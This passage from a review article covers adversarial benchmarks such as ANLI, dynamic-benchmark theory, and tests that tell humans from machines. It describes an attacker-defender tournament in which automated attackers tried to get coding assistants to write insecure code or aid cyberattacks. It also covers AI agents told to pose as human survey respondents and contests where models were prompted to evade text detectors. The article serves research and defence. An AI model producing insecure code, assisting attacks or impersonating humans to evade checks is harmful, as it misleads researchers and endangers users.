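Anyone can download ANLI with its labels, so developers may have trained models on the test items, deliberately or by accident. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of two of the models they tested, for 13-word sequences from each item's premise and hypothesis.

A search of text collected by OLMo's developers found 72% of the premises from ANLI's round 1, 71% from round 2 and 34% from round 3, compared with 21% of MNLI's. The high overlap for rounds 1 and 2 is unsurprising because they use Wikipedia passages, and a passage alone doesn't reveal the label. The search found only 18 of the 719 ANLI hypotheses with at least 13 words. The developers had therefore collected much of ANLI's source text but few of its test items. The search would miss paraphrased copies, and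 OLMo 3's own training data may contain more test items.

Having seen the passages didn't seem to make the models more robust. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the test items, for example by removing or shuffling words, and compared how much accuracy models lost on items with familiar and unfamiliar premises. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, with models losing more on familiar premises in some and on unfamiliar premises in others. Chance alone would produce about 4 such differences.

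*Lost in Inference* tested whether overlap with training data affected scores, using two models whose training data the researchers had assembled. Removing the overlapping items barely changed accuracy. For ANLI, this is limited evidence that overlap didn't matter, because nearly every item shared at least one sequence of eight tokens with the training data, so a strict definition of overlap left few clean items for comparison.

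Neither check covers closed models such as GPT-4o, whose developers don't disclose their training data. Developers may also have used ANLI's public training set, which could teach a model the habits of ANLI's writers, though it wouldn't reveal the test answers. A simple classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on the hypotheses alone got 42% to 43% on each round, about 9 points above chance.

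### Whether ANLI still depends on meaning

If a model scores well because of shortcut cues, it should keep much of its accuracy when the words that carry most of the content are missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this by deleting all nouns from the premise and hypothesis. Their measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains:

R = 100 · (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

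On round 1, for instance, the 2019 RoBERTa model's accuracy falls from 73.5% to 46.5%. Its margin above chance drops from 40.2 points to 13.2, so R is 33%.

Every model that answered directly kept 14% to 29% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI, averaged over the three rounds, compared with 36% to 72% on MNLI. Grok kept 38% on ANLI and 43% on MNLI. ANLI scores therefore still depend heavily on what the sentences are about, even for models released long after the ones ANLI was written to fool.

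Fewer shortcut cues explain only part of the difference between MNLI and ANLI. The eight language models kept 50% to 75% on new examples written in MNLI's style and 37% to 57% on new examples without its cues. Even without the cues, the figures are well above those for ANLI in nearly every case. ANLI's longer passages and greater difficulty probably account for much of the remaining difference.

### Errors that come from the labels

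Doubtful labels matter more as scores rise. If about 2.6% of ANLI's test labels are wrong, as the linguist's review of the development set suggests, they could account for about an eighth of the errors made by a model that scores 78% and about half of those made by one that scores 95%. Near the higher score, a small lead may only mean that one model matches more of the wrong labels.

*Lost in Inference* measured how much doubtful labels affected accuracy on the contested MNLI examples in ChaosNLI. Scoring the same answers against the majority vote of 100 people, instead of the original labels, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B from 64.0% to 69.7% and that of the 70B version from 57.7% to 67.5%.

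The researchers also compared the probabilities that models assigned to the three labels with the distribution of human votes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Larger models came closer to the human distribution than smaller ones, and all of them came closer than BERT. But the divergence between models and people was substantially higher than between two groups of people. On disputed examples, even a model that chooses the majority label may poorly predict how many people would disagree.

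### A theory of repeated rounds

The obvious remedy for an ageing test set is to collect another round. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied mathematically whether repeated rounds keep producing better models. Their model of the process starts from a target population D, which contains every input of interest, and an initial training distribution D₀. Each round t then has three steps:

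1. Developers train a classifier h(t) on the current distribution. Its error there is at most ε more than the lowest possible error.
2. Writers find the inputs in D that h(t) gets wrong, in the proportions in which they occur.
3. The organisers mix D₀ and the failures from all rounds so far, in equal parts, to form the next training distribution.

At the end, success is measured by the error on D of a majority vote of all the classifiers. The basic model assumes that data are unlimited, that every label is correct, and that some classifier could get everything right. It also assumes that writers find every kind of failure, which favors adversarial collection because real writers find only some.

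If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough. Each classifier would be right on every input an earlier one got wrong, so no two would share an error, and the majority vote of the three would always be right.

With imperfect training, three rounds still help a great deal. Suppose D has 10,000 equally likely inputs, D₀ is the same as D, and ε is 1%:

- The first classifier gets at most 100 inputs wrong.
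- The second trains half on D and half on those 100 failures. Its 1% error could fall entirely in one half, so it may get up to 2% of either half wrong. That is at most 200 of all inputs and 2 of the first classifier's failures.
- The third trains on three equal parts and may get up to 3% of any part wrong. That is at most 3 of the first classifier's failures and 6 of the second's.

The majority vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens on at most 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 inputs, so the error falls from 1% to at most 0.11%. In general, this argument bounds the error by 11ε², and Shirali and colleagues prove that the error after three rounds is of order ε².

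That guarantee weakens under distribution shift. If D₀ differs from D, the bound has an extra term proportional to ε · d, where d measures how much two classifiers' rate of disagreement can differ between the two distributions. When d is large, three rounds may do little better than ordinary training.

### Why progress can stall

Shirali and colleagues also prove that more rounds may not help. For any number of rounds from three upwards, and any weighting of the data or the votes, there are cases in which the final error is at least ε²/8. This happens because each round's share of the mix shrinks as failures from more rounds are added. In the example, once the mix has 100 equal parts, a classifier could get every input in one of them wrong and still meet the 1% limit. It may then repeat mistakes that an early round had corrected.

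This is a worst-case result with a very low floor. When ε is 1%, the floor is one error in 80,000 inputs, far below the 11 in 10,000 that three rounds guarantee in the example. So the theorem doesn't show that a fourth round is usually a waste of money.

To see whether stalling happens in practice, the researchers simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They first trained a model on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so that an error of zero was possible. They then trained new classifiers one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier classifiers had got wrong. Over 50 runs on SNLI and 100 on CIFAR-10, the average error of the majority vote levelled off above zero. No people took part and no new examples entered the data, so the simulation tests the training procedure but not the writers' ability to come up with something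 new.

In Wallace's experiment, by contrast, adversarial data showed an advantage only after the first four rounds. This is compatible with the theoretical result, which assumes that writers find every kind of failure in each round. Wallace's writers found only some at a time, and the experiment tested a single model trained on all the data, without a majority vote.

Wrong labels make repeated collection less useful. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 inputs have random labels in a two-label task. A classifier will get about half of them wrong whatever it has learned. If it also makes 100 real mistakes, then 150 of its 250 apparent failures, or 60%, are noise. If the next training set combines these failures equally with the original data, almost a third of it will be noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, these inputs can remain a substantial part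 of the data for many rounds. Disputed examples would have a similar effect, since writers could keep finding "failures" on them.

### A costlier design

Shirali and colleagues show that a hierarchical design can get below the floor. The organisers run three ordinary rounds and treat the majority vote of the three classifiers as a single model. Writers then look for that combined model's failures. The organisers include these failures in the starting data for a second set of three rounds, then repeat the process for a third set. The final answer is a majority vote among the three combined models.

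If D₀ is close to D, the error is of order ε³ instead of ε². Ignoring constant factors, an ε of 1% gives about one error in a million instead of one in 10,000. The researchers had hoped each extra layer would square the error, which would give ε⁴, but they prove that this design can't guarantee that.

A two-layer design takes nine rounds of training instead of three, and a three-layer design would take 27. The sets of rounds can't run in parallel, because each set starts from failures of the models before it. ANLI stopped after three rounds, and Wallace's experiment stopped after twenty but used only ten paragraphs, so designs with more than two layers are probably impractical.

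### Questions that large language models fail

Some newer benchmarks keep the selection step but use large language models as targets and don't retrain them. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, consists of difficult academic questions. Contributors submitted questions with checkable answers, and several leading models tried each one. The organisers dropped any the models could answer, and experts reviewed the rest. Partly because of this selection, scores on the text-only questions started low, at 13.4% in early 2025. They had reached 61.4% by September 2026.

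Some of the remaining questions may have wrong answer keys. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. If that is right, the set will stop measuring progress in those subjects well before scores reach 100%.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, used a milder rule. Writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question if at least one was wrong. If each answer independently had a 40% chance of being wrong, this rule would keep 87% of the questions, whereas requiring all four to be wrong would keep less than 3%. The milder rule leaves a test set much closer to what people originally wrote, and the models used for screening can still score well above zero on it.

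### Tournaments between attackers and defenders

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at Amazon in which both the attackers and the defenders kept changing. Five university teams built automated attackers, which tried to get coding assistants to produce insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Five other teams built the defending assistants, all from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and tried to make them safe without making them less useful. In each of four tournaments, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender, each up to five exchanges long. Teams studied the results of each tournament before the next one. The competition produced 19,683 labelled conversations.

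In this design, attackers competed for the most wins across all five defenders, so a trick that worked on only one of them was of limited value. However, the win rates are hard to compare over time, because a drop between the first and last tournaments could mean either that the defenders improved or that the attackers fell behind.

Deciding who won was harder than in NLI. A program first checked the defender's code for security flaws, and any flaw it found counted as a win for the attacker, even though such programs sometimes flag safe code. Three people with cybersecurity experience then judged the remaining conversations. In a set of 3,900 conversations, they agreed unanimously on 73%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.385, compared with about 0.7 for ANLI. Most of the unanimous judgments were that the attack had failed. Of the 593 conversations that the majority counted as successful attacks,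 62% were decided by a two-to-one vote. As in the filtered NLI sets, people disagreed most about the model's apparent failures.

Goyal and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the conversations. This improved its results by 18.47% on an outside test of secure code generation and by 29.42% on an outside test about assistance with cyberattacks. But as a fixed test set, the conversations would become less informative over time, as ANLI did, because they record attacks on these five teams' defenders.

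## Whether such a benchmark can identify machine-written text

The claim that adversarial benchmarks can "detect machines" may mean any of three things. It may mean that a benchmark such as ANLI can serve as a detector, a system that estimates whether a machine wrote a given text. It may mean that questions people get right and models get wrong can show whether a respondent is a machine. Or it may mean that researchers can separate machine-written from human-written text while building a benchmark. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others.

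### Why ANLI can't serve as a detector

A model trained on ANLI only labels the relationship between two passages as entailment, contradiction or neutral. None of these labels indicates whether a student or a machine wrote an essay.

ANLI also has no machine-written examples for training a detector, because Nie and colleagues hired people to write every hypothesis. A researcher could have a language model write hypotheses for the same passages and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. But Dinan's team found that people write differently when they are trying to fool a model, so the classifier might learn to recognise text written to fool BERT and RoBERTa rather than human writing in general.

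Models trained on ANLI seem to learn its writers' habits, but those habits distinguish one person from another, not people from machines. A score on the benchmark measures how well a model judges these inferences, so Grok 4.7's 78% on ANLI is not evidence about who wrote any text.

### Questions that people pass and models fail

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Bot or Human?* that a website could detect a chatbot by asking it a single question. Some of their questions were easy for people and hard for the models of the time, such as replacing the letters of "peach" according to a rule to get "mango". Others were easy for models and hard for people. Ten participants answered ten questions of each kind, with 10 seconds for most questions and 30 for the slower ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

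| Question | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to write code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a 30-character string | 100 | 21 | 100 |
| Spell a word after swapping letters | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| Make random edits to a string | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Count the islands on a small map | 100 | 7 | 100 |
| Pick out an object in pictures made of keyboard characters | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Recall obscure facts or long lists | 6 | 99 | not tested |
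| Multiply two four-digit numbers, to within 10% | 2 | 99 | not tested |

In 2023, GPT-4 could already pass four of the five human-friendly tests if told to write a program. Wang and colleagues warned that later models might learn when to do this without being told, and that their method might stop working.

### How much several answers prove

Suppose people answer 90% of items correctly and a model answers 30%. A correct answer is then three times as likely to come from a person, so it multiplies the odds that the respondent is human by 3. Five independent correct answers multiply the odds by 3^5 = 243. A wrong answer is seven times as likely to come from the model (70% against 10%), so it divides the odds by 7. In general, after c correct answers and w wrong ones,

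odds of a human after the test = odds before · (h/m)^c · ((1 − h)/(1 − m))^w

where h is people's accuracy and m is the model's.

The conclusion also depends on how common machines are. If half of all respondents are machines, five correct answers make it 99.6% likely that the respondent is human. If 99 in 100 are machines, as might happen when bots flood a website, that probability falls to 71%. Requiring five correct answers would also reject 41% of people. Allowing one mistake would admit 92% of people and about 3% of machines.

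The figure of 243 holds only if the model's answers are independent, which they may not be. Suppose 30% of bots write code and get every item right, while the rest get every item wrong. The model's average is still 30%, but a bot now has a 30% chance of answering all five correctly, compared with 59% for a person, so five correct answers favour a human by only about 2 to 1.

Once the model also reaches 90%, each answer is as likely to come from a machine as from a person, so the ratio is 1 and asking more questions doesn't help. Models have nearly matched people on ANLI's items. An individual annotator agrees with the majority label about 82% of the time, while the RoBERTa models used in round 3 scored 20% on that round. Five correct answers would have favoured a human over those models by about 1,000 to 1, but would favour a human over Grok 4.7, which scores 78%, by about 1.3 to 1.

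Even when such questions work, they test only a live respondent, so they can't show who wrote a finished essay or review. The test also fails if the respondent gets help. A person can pass questions on to a chatbot and type in its answers, or a bot's operator can pay people to solve the questions the bot fails. A time limit makes both harder but doesn't rule them out.

### Newer tests of live respondents

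Letter counting was still a weakness in 2025, when *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* listed it among the easy problems that the most advanced models got wrong.

Models also still struggle to read ASCII art, which is pictures made of keyboard characters. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested them on 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits drawn in this style. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models read none of them correctly, either as text or as images. Chong states that most people can read such strings.

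The zero score makes the gap look wider than it is, because one wrong character counts as failure. On the images, Gemini 3 Flash's answers were on average 55% similar to the correct strings, so it got roughly half the characters right. A model that reads each character correctly 55% of the time would get a whole 11-character string right about once in 700 tries. At 95% per character, it would succeed more than half the time. An attacker could also use the puzzle-making method to produce training examples, each in about a hundredth of a second. Chong is unsure whether the weakness will last, and newer models have already replaced those in the study.

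Online surveys are a more realistic setting, since many researchers rely on them. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) told nine AI agents (language models with software that lets them click and type in a browser) to pose as people and had each complete the same survey 40 times. The agents failed one check, a question about a visual illusion, in 0% to 43% of runs. Even if every person passes, a correct answer therefore favours a human over an agent by less than 2 to 1.

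Other checks caught some agents every time and always missed others. An instruction hidden from human readers caught all five agents that used the same browser extension, but none of the other four. A record of attempts to paste text caught two commercial agents in every run and none of the rest. Three of the agents ran on a single powerful desktop computer and cost nothing to run beyond electricity, so cost may not deter people from using them for much longer.

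The agents' written answers differed from people's much more than their timing or ratings did. Rilla and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers keep and analyse open-ended answers. However, they measured the distance between the average agent and the average person, and even a large distance doesn't show how often a researcher would misjudge a single short answer.

Another approach is to look at how respondents reach their answers. In a mental rotation task, for example, people usually take longer the further they have to turn a shape. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gave 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and collected 150 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It favours this approach over checking answers. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of online psychology experiments, likewise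 finds that an agent can complete an experiment without reproducing typical human patterns. But it also cites early evidence that agents can imitate some of these patterns, including the spread of people's response times, so this difference may disappear too.

### Filtering out recognisable machine-written answers

The filtering behind SWAG and HellaSwag, a forerunner of AFLite, did involve detecting machine-written text. Each SWAG question gives the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings. The correct ending comes from the real caption, and a language model wrote nearly all the others. A system could therefore score well by working out which ending a person wrote, without understanding the scene.

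To prevent this, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, had a language model write 1,023 endings for each caption. They trained a group of four simple classifiers to tell real endings from machine-written ones by stylistic cues such as length and word choice. Whenever the classifiers easily recognised a machine-written ending, the researchers replaced it with a harder one, then retrained the classifiers on a new split of the data. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed endings that were gibberish or too plausible.

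The filtering worked against those classifiers, but BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to human performance. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw the four endings without the caption. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. BERT had evidently learned to recognise machine-written endings by their vocabulary and style, including cues that the original classifiers had missed.

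Zellers and colleagues then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's original language model, no matter how many endings they replaced, but it fell close to chance on endings from GPT, a stronger language model. Whether a classifier can detect machine-written text thus depends on both the classifier and the model that wrote the text.

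BERT's accuracy also rose with the length of the ending. For how-to articles, its accuracy after filtering was about 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two and 50% on three. Longer text provides more evidence that a machine wrote it, and gives people more chances to spot nonsense. On the two-sentence endings, people chose correctly 93.5% of the time and BERT 41.1%. On the much shorter video captions, people scored only 60% at first, because some of the machine-written endings left after filtering were plausible. Crowd workers replaced these over several rounds, and in the finished dataset people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

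These classifiers had an easier task than a general detector. They had to pick the one real ending from several for the same sentence, and they had trained on text from the same generator. Someone checking an essay usually has only the essay and doesn't know which model, if any, produced it. The finished dataset can't identify machine-written text either, because the filtering removed the examples on which detection worked best.

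### Crowd workers who use language models

Adversarial data collection assumes that people write and verify the examples. This was a safe assumption in 2019, but crowd workers can now use a language model to do either.

The first well-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words, and kept 46 summaries by 44 people. They trained their own classifier because GPTZero, a commercial detector, had recognised only 6 of 10 summaries that they had produced with ChatGPT. The human examples were the original abstracts and summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT, and the machine-written examples were summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions as the workers. The classifier was 99% accurate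 on summaries held back from training, and 97% accurate on summaries of abstracts that were not in the training data.

The classifier labeled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, each estimated share has a margin of error of 12 to 15 percentage points.

Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier didn't use. Five workers typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. This is weak evidence of a low false positive rate (the share of human-written texts labelled machine-written), because a classifier with a rate of 20% would also get all five right about a third of the time. The pasted summaries are better evidence that the classifier works. Of the 13 that had little wording in common with the abstract, it labelled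 10 machine-written even at the stricter threshold.

The team then moved to Prolific, a platform designed for academic research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers had used a language model for the same task. They also divided 720 other workers among nine conditions. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a model. The estimate fell to 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use one and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 flagged by strict behavioural rules admitted using a model.

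Data from 2025 suggest that the platform matters a great deal. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged respondents who admitted using a language model, who copied a question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions. These rules flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but nobody knows how many of them had used a model. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of respondents had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators with many accounts may have submitted some of the responses.

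The 8% doesn't show that use on Prolific has declined since 2023. Writing a summary is more tedious than answering a short survey, and the two studies counted differently. In the unrestricted condition of the 2023 study, the strict behavioural rules flagged only 10.9% of workers, although the classifier's estimate was 27.6%.

Xu and Malkin also found that a question with no right answer separated the groups. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with 1 of the 153 others. At face value, this suggests that people using machine help are about 50 times as likely to name a scientist. But 41 of the 46 flagged respondents came from Mechanical Turk and all but 8 of the others from Prolific, so the answers may partly reflect differences between the platforms. The same differences complicate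 the results of a reading-comprehension question that leading models answer easily. The flagged respondents did worse on it, with 67% answering correctly compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

None of these studies covers adversarial data collection, where the bonus for fooling the target model gives writers a reason to seek help from a stronger one. Such help could make the examples less varied, and variety was the main advantage of the adversarial examples in Wallace's experiment. In the Prolific study, the summaries that the classifier labelled machine-written scored 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the rest. The machine-written summaries also kept more of the abstracts' key terms, so they might do better in an ordinary quality check.

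Verifiers are harder to monitor than writers because they choose a label and leave no text to analyse. If they copy a language model's answer, a "verified" error means only that one model disagreed with another. ANLI's writers and verifiers finished three years before ChatGPT appeared, so this is a problem for newer collections rather than for ANLI.

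## Testing text detectors with adversarially collected examples

The method used to collect ANLI can also test a text detector, with the detector as the target model. In each round, testers submit texts intended to fool the detector, and its developers then retrain it on the ones it misclassified. The detector can fail by labelling a machine-written text as human-written or a human-written text as machine-written (a false positive).

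### Recording who wrote each text

ANLI's verifiers could read a pair and judge whether its label was right, but this check doesn't work for text detectors because reading a text doesn't reveal who wrote it. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* that people struggle to recognise generated text reliably. If three readers were each independently right 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right only about 65% of the time.

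Organisers therefore have to record who or what wrote each text when they collect it. For a machine-written text, they can keep the model's name and the prompt. For a human-written text, they need either one that predates capable language models or a writer they supervised or trust.

Mistakes in this record are especially harmful. As in ANLI, they would be concentrated among the target's apparent failures, but here nobody could find and remove them by rereading the texts.

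Readers can still check whether a text makes sense. A garbled text that gets past a detector is a poor test, because few people would pass it off as their own.

### False positives and base rates

The number of texts a detector misses and the number it wrongly flags both depend on how common machine-written texts are. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and its detector catches 90 of these. People wrote the other 900, so each percentage point in the false positive rate adds 9 wrongly flagged essays.

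| False positive rate | Human-written essays flagged | All essays flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 91% |
| 5% | 45 | 135 | 67% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 50% |

At a rate of 10%, half of the flags are wrong, although the detector is right about 90% of the essays of each kind. In general,

share of flags that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of texts that are machine-written, t is the share of those that the detector catches and f is the false positive rate. The rarer machine-written texts are, the less a flag proves. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, the detector would catch 18 of them, and even a 1% false positive rate would add about 10 wrong flags, more than a third of the total.

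### PAN and ELOQUENT

The yearly Voight-Kampff contest comes close to adversarial collection for detectors. PAN, a workshop series on the analysis of writing style, runs it jointly with ELOQUENT, which has evaluated text from language models since 2024. PAN invites teams to build detectors, and ELOQUENT invites other teams to submit texts that are hard to detect.

In 2024, each detector received one text by a person and one by a machine and had to pick the human one, which turned out to be easy. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version for the 2025 edition, in which the detector judges one text at a time.

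ELOQUENT's organisers started with 22 human-written texts of 350 to 700 words, including scam letters, part of a treaty, passages from novels and a Nobel Peace Prize speech. ChatGPT summarised each one. The attacking teams received only the summaries and could give language models any instructions they liked to produce new texts from them.

The overview reports 13 new test sets of 22 texts each, but its results table lists only ten sets, from five teams. The table is probably incomplete, because the full test collection contains 285 machine-written texts from ELOQUENT, one fewer than 13 sets would supply.

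The hardest set has a score of 0.63 (0.626 in the table). This is an error score, equal to 1 minus C@1 averaged over all the participating detectors, so a higher score means a harder set. C@1 is a form of accuracy that allows a detector to leave a text undecided and credits it with its average accuracy on the rest. The average detector missed about 14 of the 22 texts in the hardest set and about 2 in the easiest. One team used the same language model for two sets that scored 0.280 and 0.626, so the instructions mattered a great deal.

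### How the 2025 detectors did

Individual detectors differed widely from the average. Most of the 24 teams' detectors scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the ELOQUENT texts, but the winning one, by Macko, did well on them too and had a mean score of 0.989 over all parts of the test collection. Macko fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts, then chose the version that did best on 2,000 texts from 18 other detection datasets. Bevendorff and colleagues credit the result to training on altered texts and using outside data to choose the version.

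Most of the other teams gained little from more elaborate designs. A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and short phrases scored 0.922, and only eight teams are listed above it. One of the eight has scores identical to the classifier's on every measure, so that team may have submitted the same program.

The ranking also gives little weight to false positives. The winner's false positive rate was 0.6%, but another detector labelled every human-written text as machine-written and still had a mean score of 0.870. This was slightly above the 0.863 of Binoculars, a well-known detector that the organisers ran for comparison. About 70% of the test texts were machine-written, and some parts of the collection contained no human-written texts, so a detector could flag everything and still do well on several measures.

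On ELOQUENT's 22 human-written texts, the average false positive rate was 15%. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all the errors to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to large language models. That can't be right, because errors on only two texts would give an average rate of at most 9%, and the detector that flagged everything also misjudged the other 20. The two texts may still account for most of the errors.

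The organisers took their human-written texts either from sources with copies from before 2020 or directly from the authors. The introduction to language models dates from 2025, so its label as human-written must depend on the author's word. If a language model had helped to write it, some of the apparent false positives would be correct detections.

### Who writes the attacks

The teams in this contest chose models to generate the attacks, wrote the models' instructions and sometimes processed the output further. *ELOQUENT Lab at CLEF 2026* (2026) states that the organisers design the lab's tasks to minimise human effort in assessment where possible, so the reliance on automation is deliberate.

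The texts closest to a human-written attack in the 2025 collection are 72 essays from two older studies of writing style, in which volunteers described their neighbourhoods while trying to hide their personal style. Detectors still classified most of these essays as human, and did worse on essays by language models that were told to disguise their style. The comparison is uneven because the volunteers weren't trying to write like a machine. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that language models didn't exist when the volunteers wrote, so the essays are certain to be human-written.

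Nobody in the contest wrote a human text so that a detector would flag it. The contest therefore left out the half of the method that would show which honest writers a detector is likely to flag wrongly.

The contest differs from ANLI in two other ways. Attacking teams submitted their texts through a form and had no chance to revise them after seeing the competing detectors' answers. The organisers also kept the texts that failed to fool any detector. An ELOQUENT error score is therefore closer to a live error rate than to a score on a fixed set of examples that one target model got wrong, and it doesn't penalise one detector for having been the target.

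Another 2025 task dealt with mixed authorship. Detectors had to sort texts into six categories, such as human-written and then polished by a machine, or machine-written and then edited by a person. The best of 21 detectors reached an F1 of only 0.65, against 0.48 for the baseline. Recording only "human" or "machine" would be too crude for such texts.

### The 2026 edition

For the third edition, the organisers told language models to imitate particular human authors. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the test set would also contain surprises such as new models or unknown alterations, but the texts would again be essays, news and fiction. ELOQUENT's teams again supplied difficult texts.

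One detector team prepared for the surprises by giving up some accuracy on the training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) explains that, in another of that year's tasks, clues tied to particular language models separated the two classes well in training but never appeared in texts from a new domain. The team's Voight-Kampff detector therefore uses only 44 general features, such as vocabulary variety and the number of sentences.

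Galat and Rizoiu (2026) took part in ELOQUENT as attackers and report taking the top five places on its leaderboard. In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, they found that detectors retrained on the previous year's kinds of text caught nearly all texts of those kinds but missed many texts of new kinds.

PAN also planned a contest on watermarks, hidden signals that a system adds to its text to show that a machine wrote it. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which programs add a watermark to a text and must find it again after the organisers have altered the text automatically. A surviving watermark can show that a text came from a particular system. Not every model adds one, though, so a text without a watermark may still be machine-written.

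### RAID and its fixed list of alterations

A test set can be much larger if a program makes all the difficult examples. For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) started with 14,971 human-written documents in eight domains: paper abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia. They had 11 language models write counterparts under several generation settings, which produced 509,014 texts. They then applied 11 kinds of automatic alteration to the human and model texts, from small changes in spelling or spacing to paraphrasing. Counting the unaltered version, each text has 12 versions, for a total of 6,287,820 texts.

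RAID's alterations don't depend on any detector's output, and nobody selected texts because a detector failed on them. RAID therefore has no target model, so it avoids the problem in ANLI, where models related to BERT and RoBERTa get lower scores because the examples were chosen to fool those two. However, RAID's list of alterations is fixed and public, so developers can prepare for it. A person who watches a detector's output might find a weakness that the list doesn't cover.

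RAID contains more than 30 machine-written texts for every human-written one. In such a mixture, more than 99% of the texts flagged by the detector in the school example would be machine-written, even though it wrongly flags 10% of human-written texts. Dugan and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of the human-written texts, and report the share of machine-written texts it catches.

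The study tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial. The detectors caught between 35% and 85% of unaltered machine-written texts. One commercial detector, ZeroGPT, had a false positive rate of at least 16.9% at every threshold, so its result isn't comparable with the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on text from new models. For example, a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output caught 96% of GPT-2's texts but only 34% of GPT-4's. Changing the generation settings also lowered accuracy by up to 38 points.

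The 2025 shared task *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* used RAID to test whether a single detector could handle many domains, models and alterations if all of them appeared in its training data. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. At a 5% false positive rate, the best detector caught 99.4% of the unaltered machine-written texts. With altered texts included, the best two teams, Leidos and Pangram, each caught 97.7%.

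These high scores are on a familiar distribution, since participants had training examples from every domain and model, and the program code for every alteration. Dugan and colleagues caution that the results don't imply that detectors will generalise to unseen models.

The organisers also helped the detectors by fitting a separate threshold for each detector and domain, but in practice the domain of a text may be unknown. Each domain had only 200 human-written test documents, so about ten of them determined where the threshold fell.

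RAID also contains shortcut cues. Among the recipes the organisers inspected, only the machine-written ones had numbered steps. When they removed the most obvious cues and retrained a RoBERTa detector, its score fell from 92.7% to 89.7%. Cues therefore explain part of the high scores, but this small experiment can't show how much of their effect remained after the cleaning.

Some teams used an automated method similar to adversarial collection. Pangram searched the training set for the machine-written texts that its detector misjudged most badly, added them and their human-written counterparts to its training data, and retrained. Two others of the top four teams concentrated on hard examples too. Leidos did just as well but was not reported to have used the technique, so the technique may not have been decisive.

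### Detectors on unfamiliar topics

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* kept the test distribution fixed. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, measured the effect of changing it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MAGE, a benchmark with ten topic domains and texts from 27 language models. In each of ten runs, they trained on nine domains and tested on the remaining one, so the test topic was new but the language models were the same.

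Over the ten runs, the detectors scored 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written texts. They gave 3,019 of the human-written texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written. These texts came from unseen domains of the same benchmark, so a fairly modest shift was enough to make the detectors misclassify most of the human-written texts.

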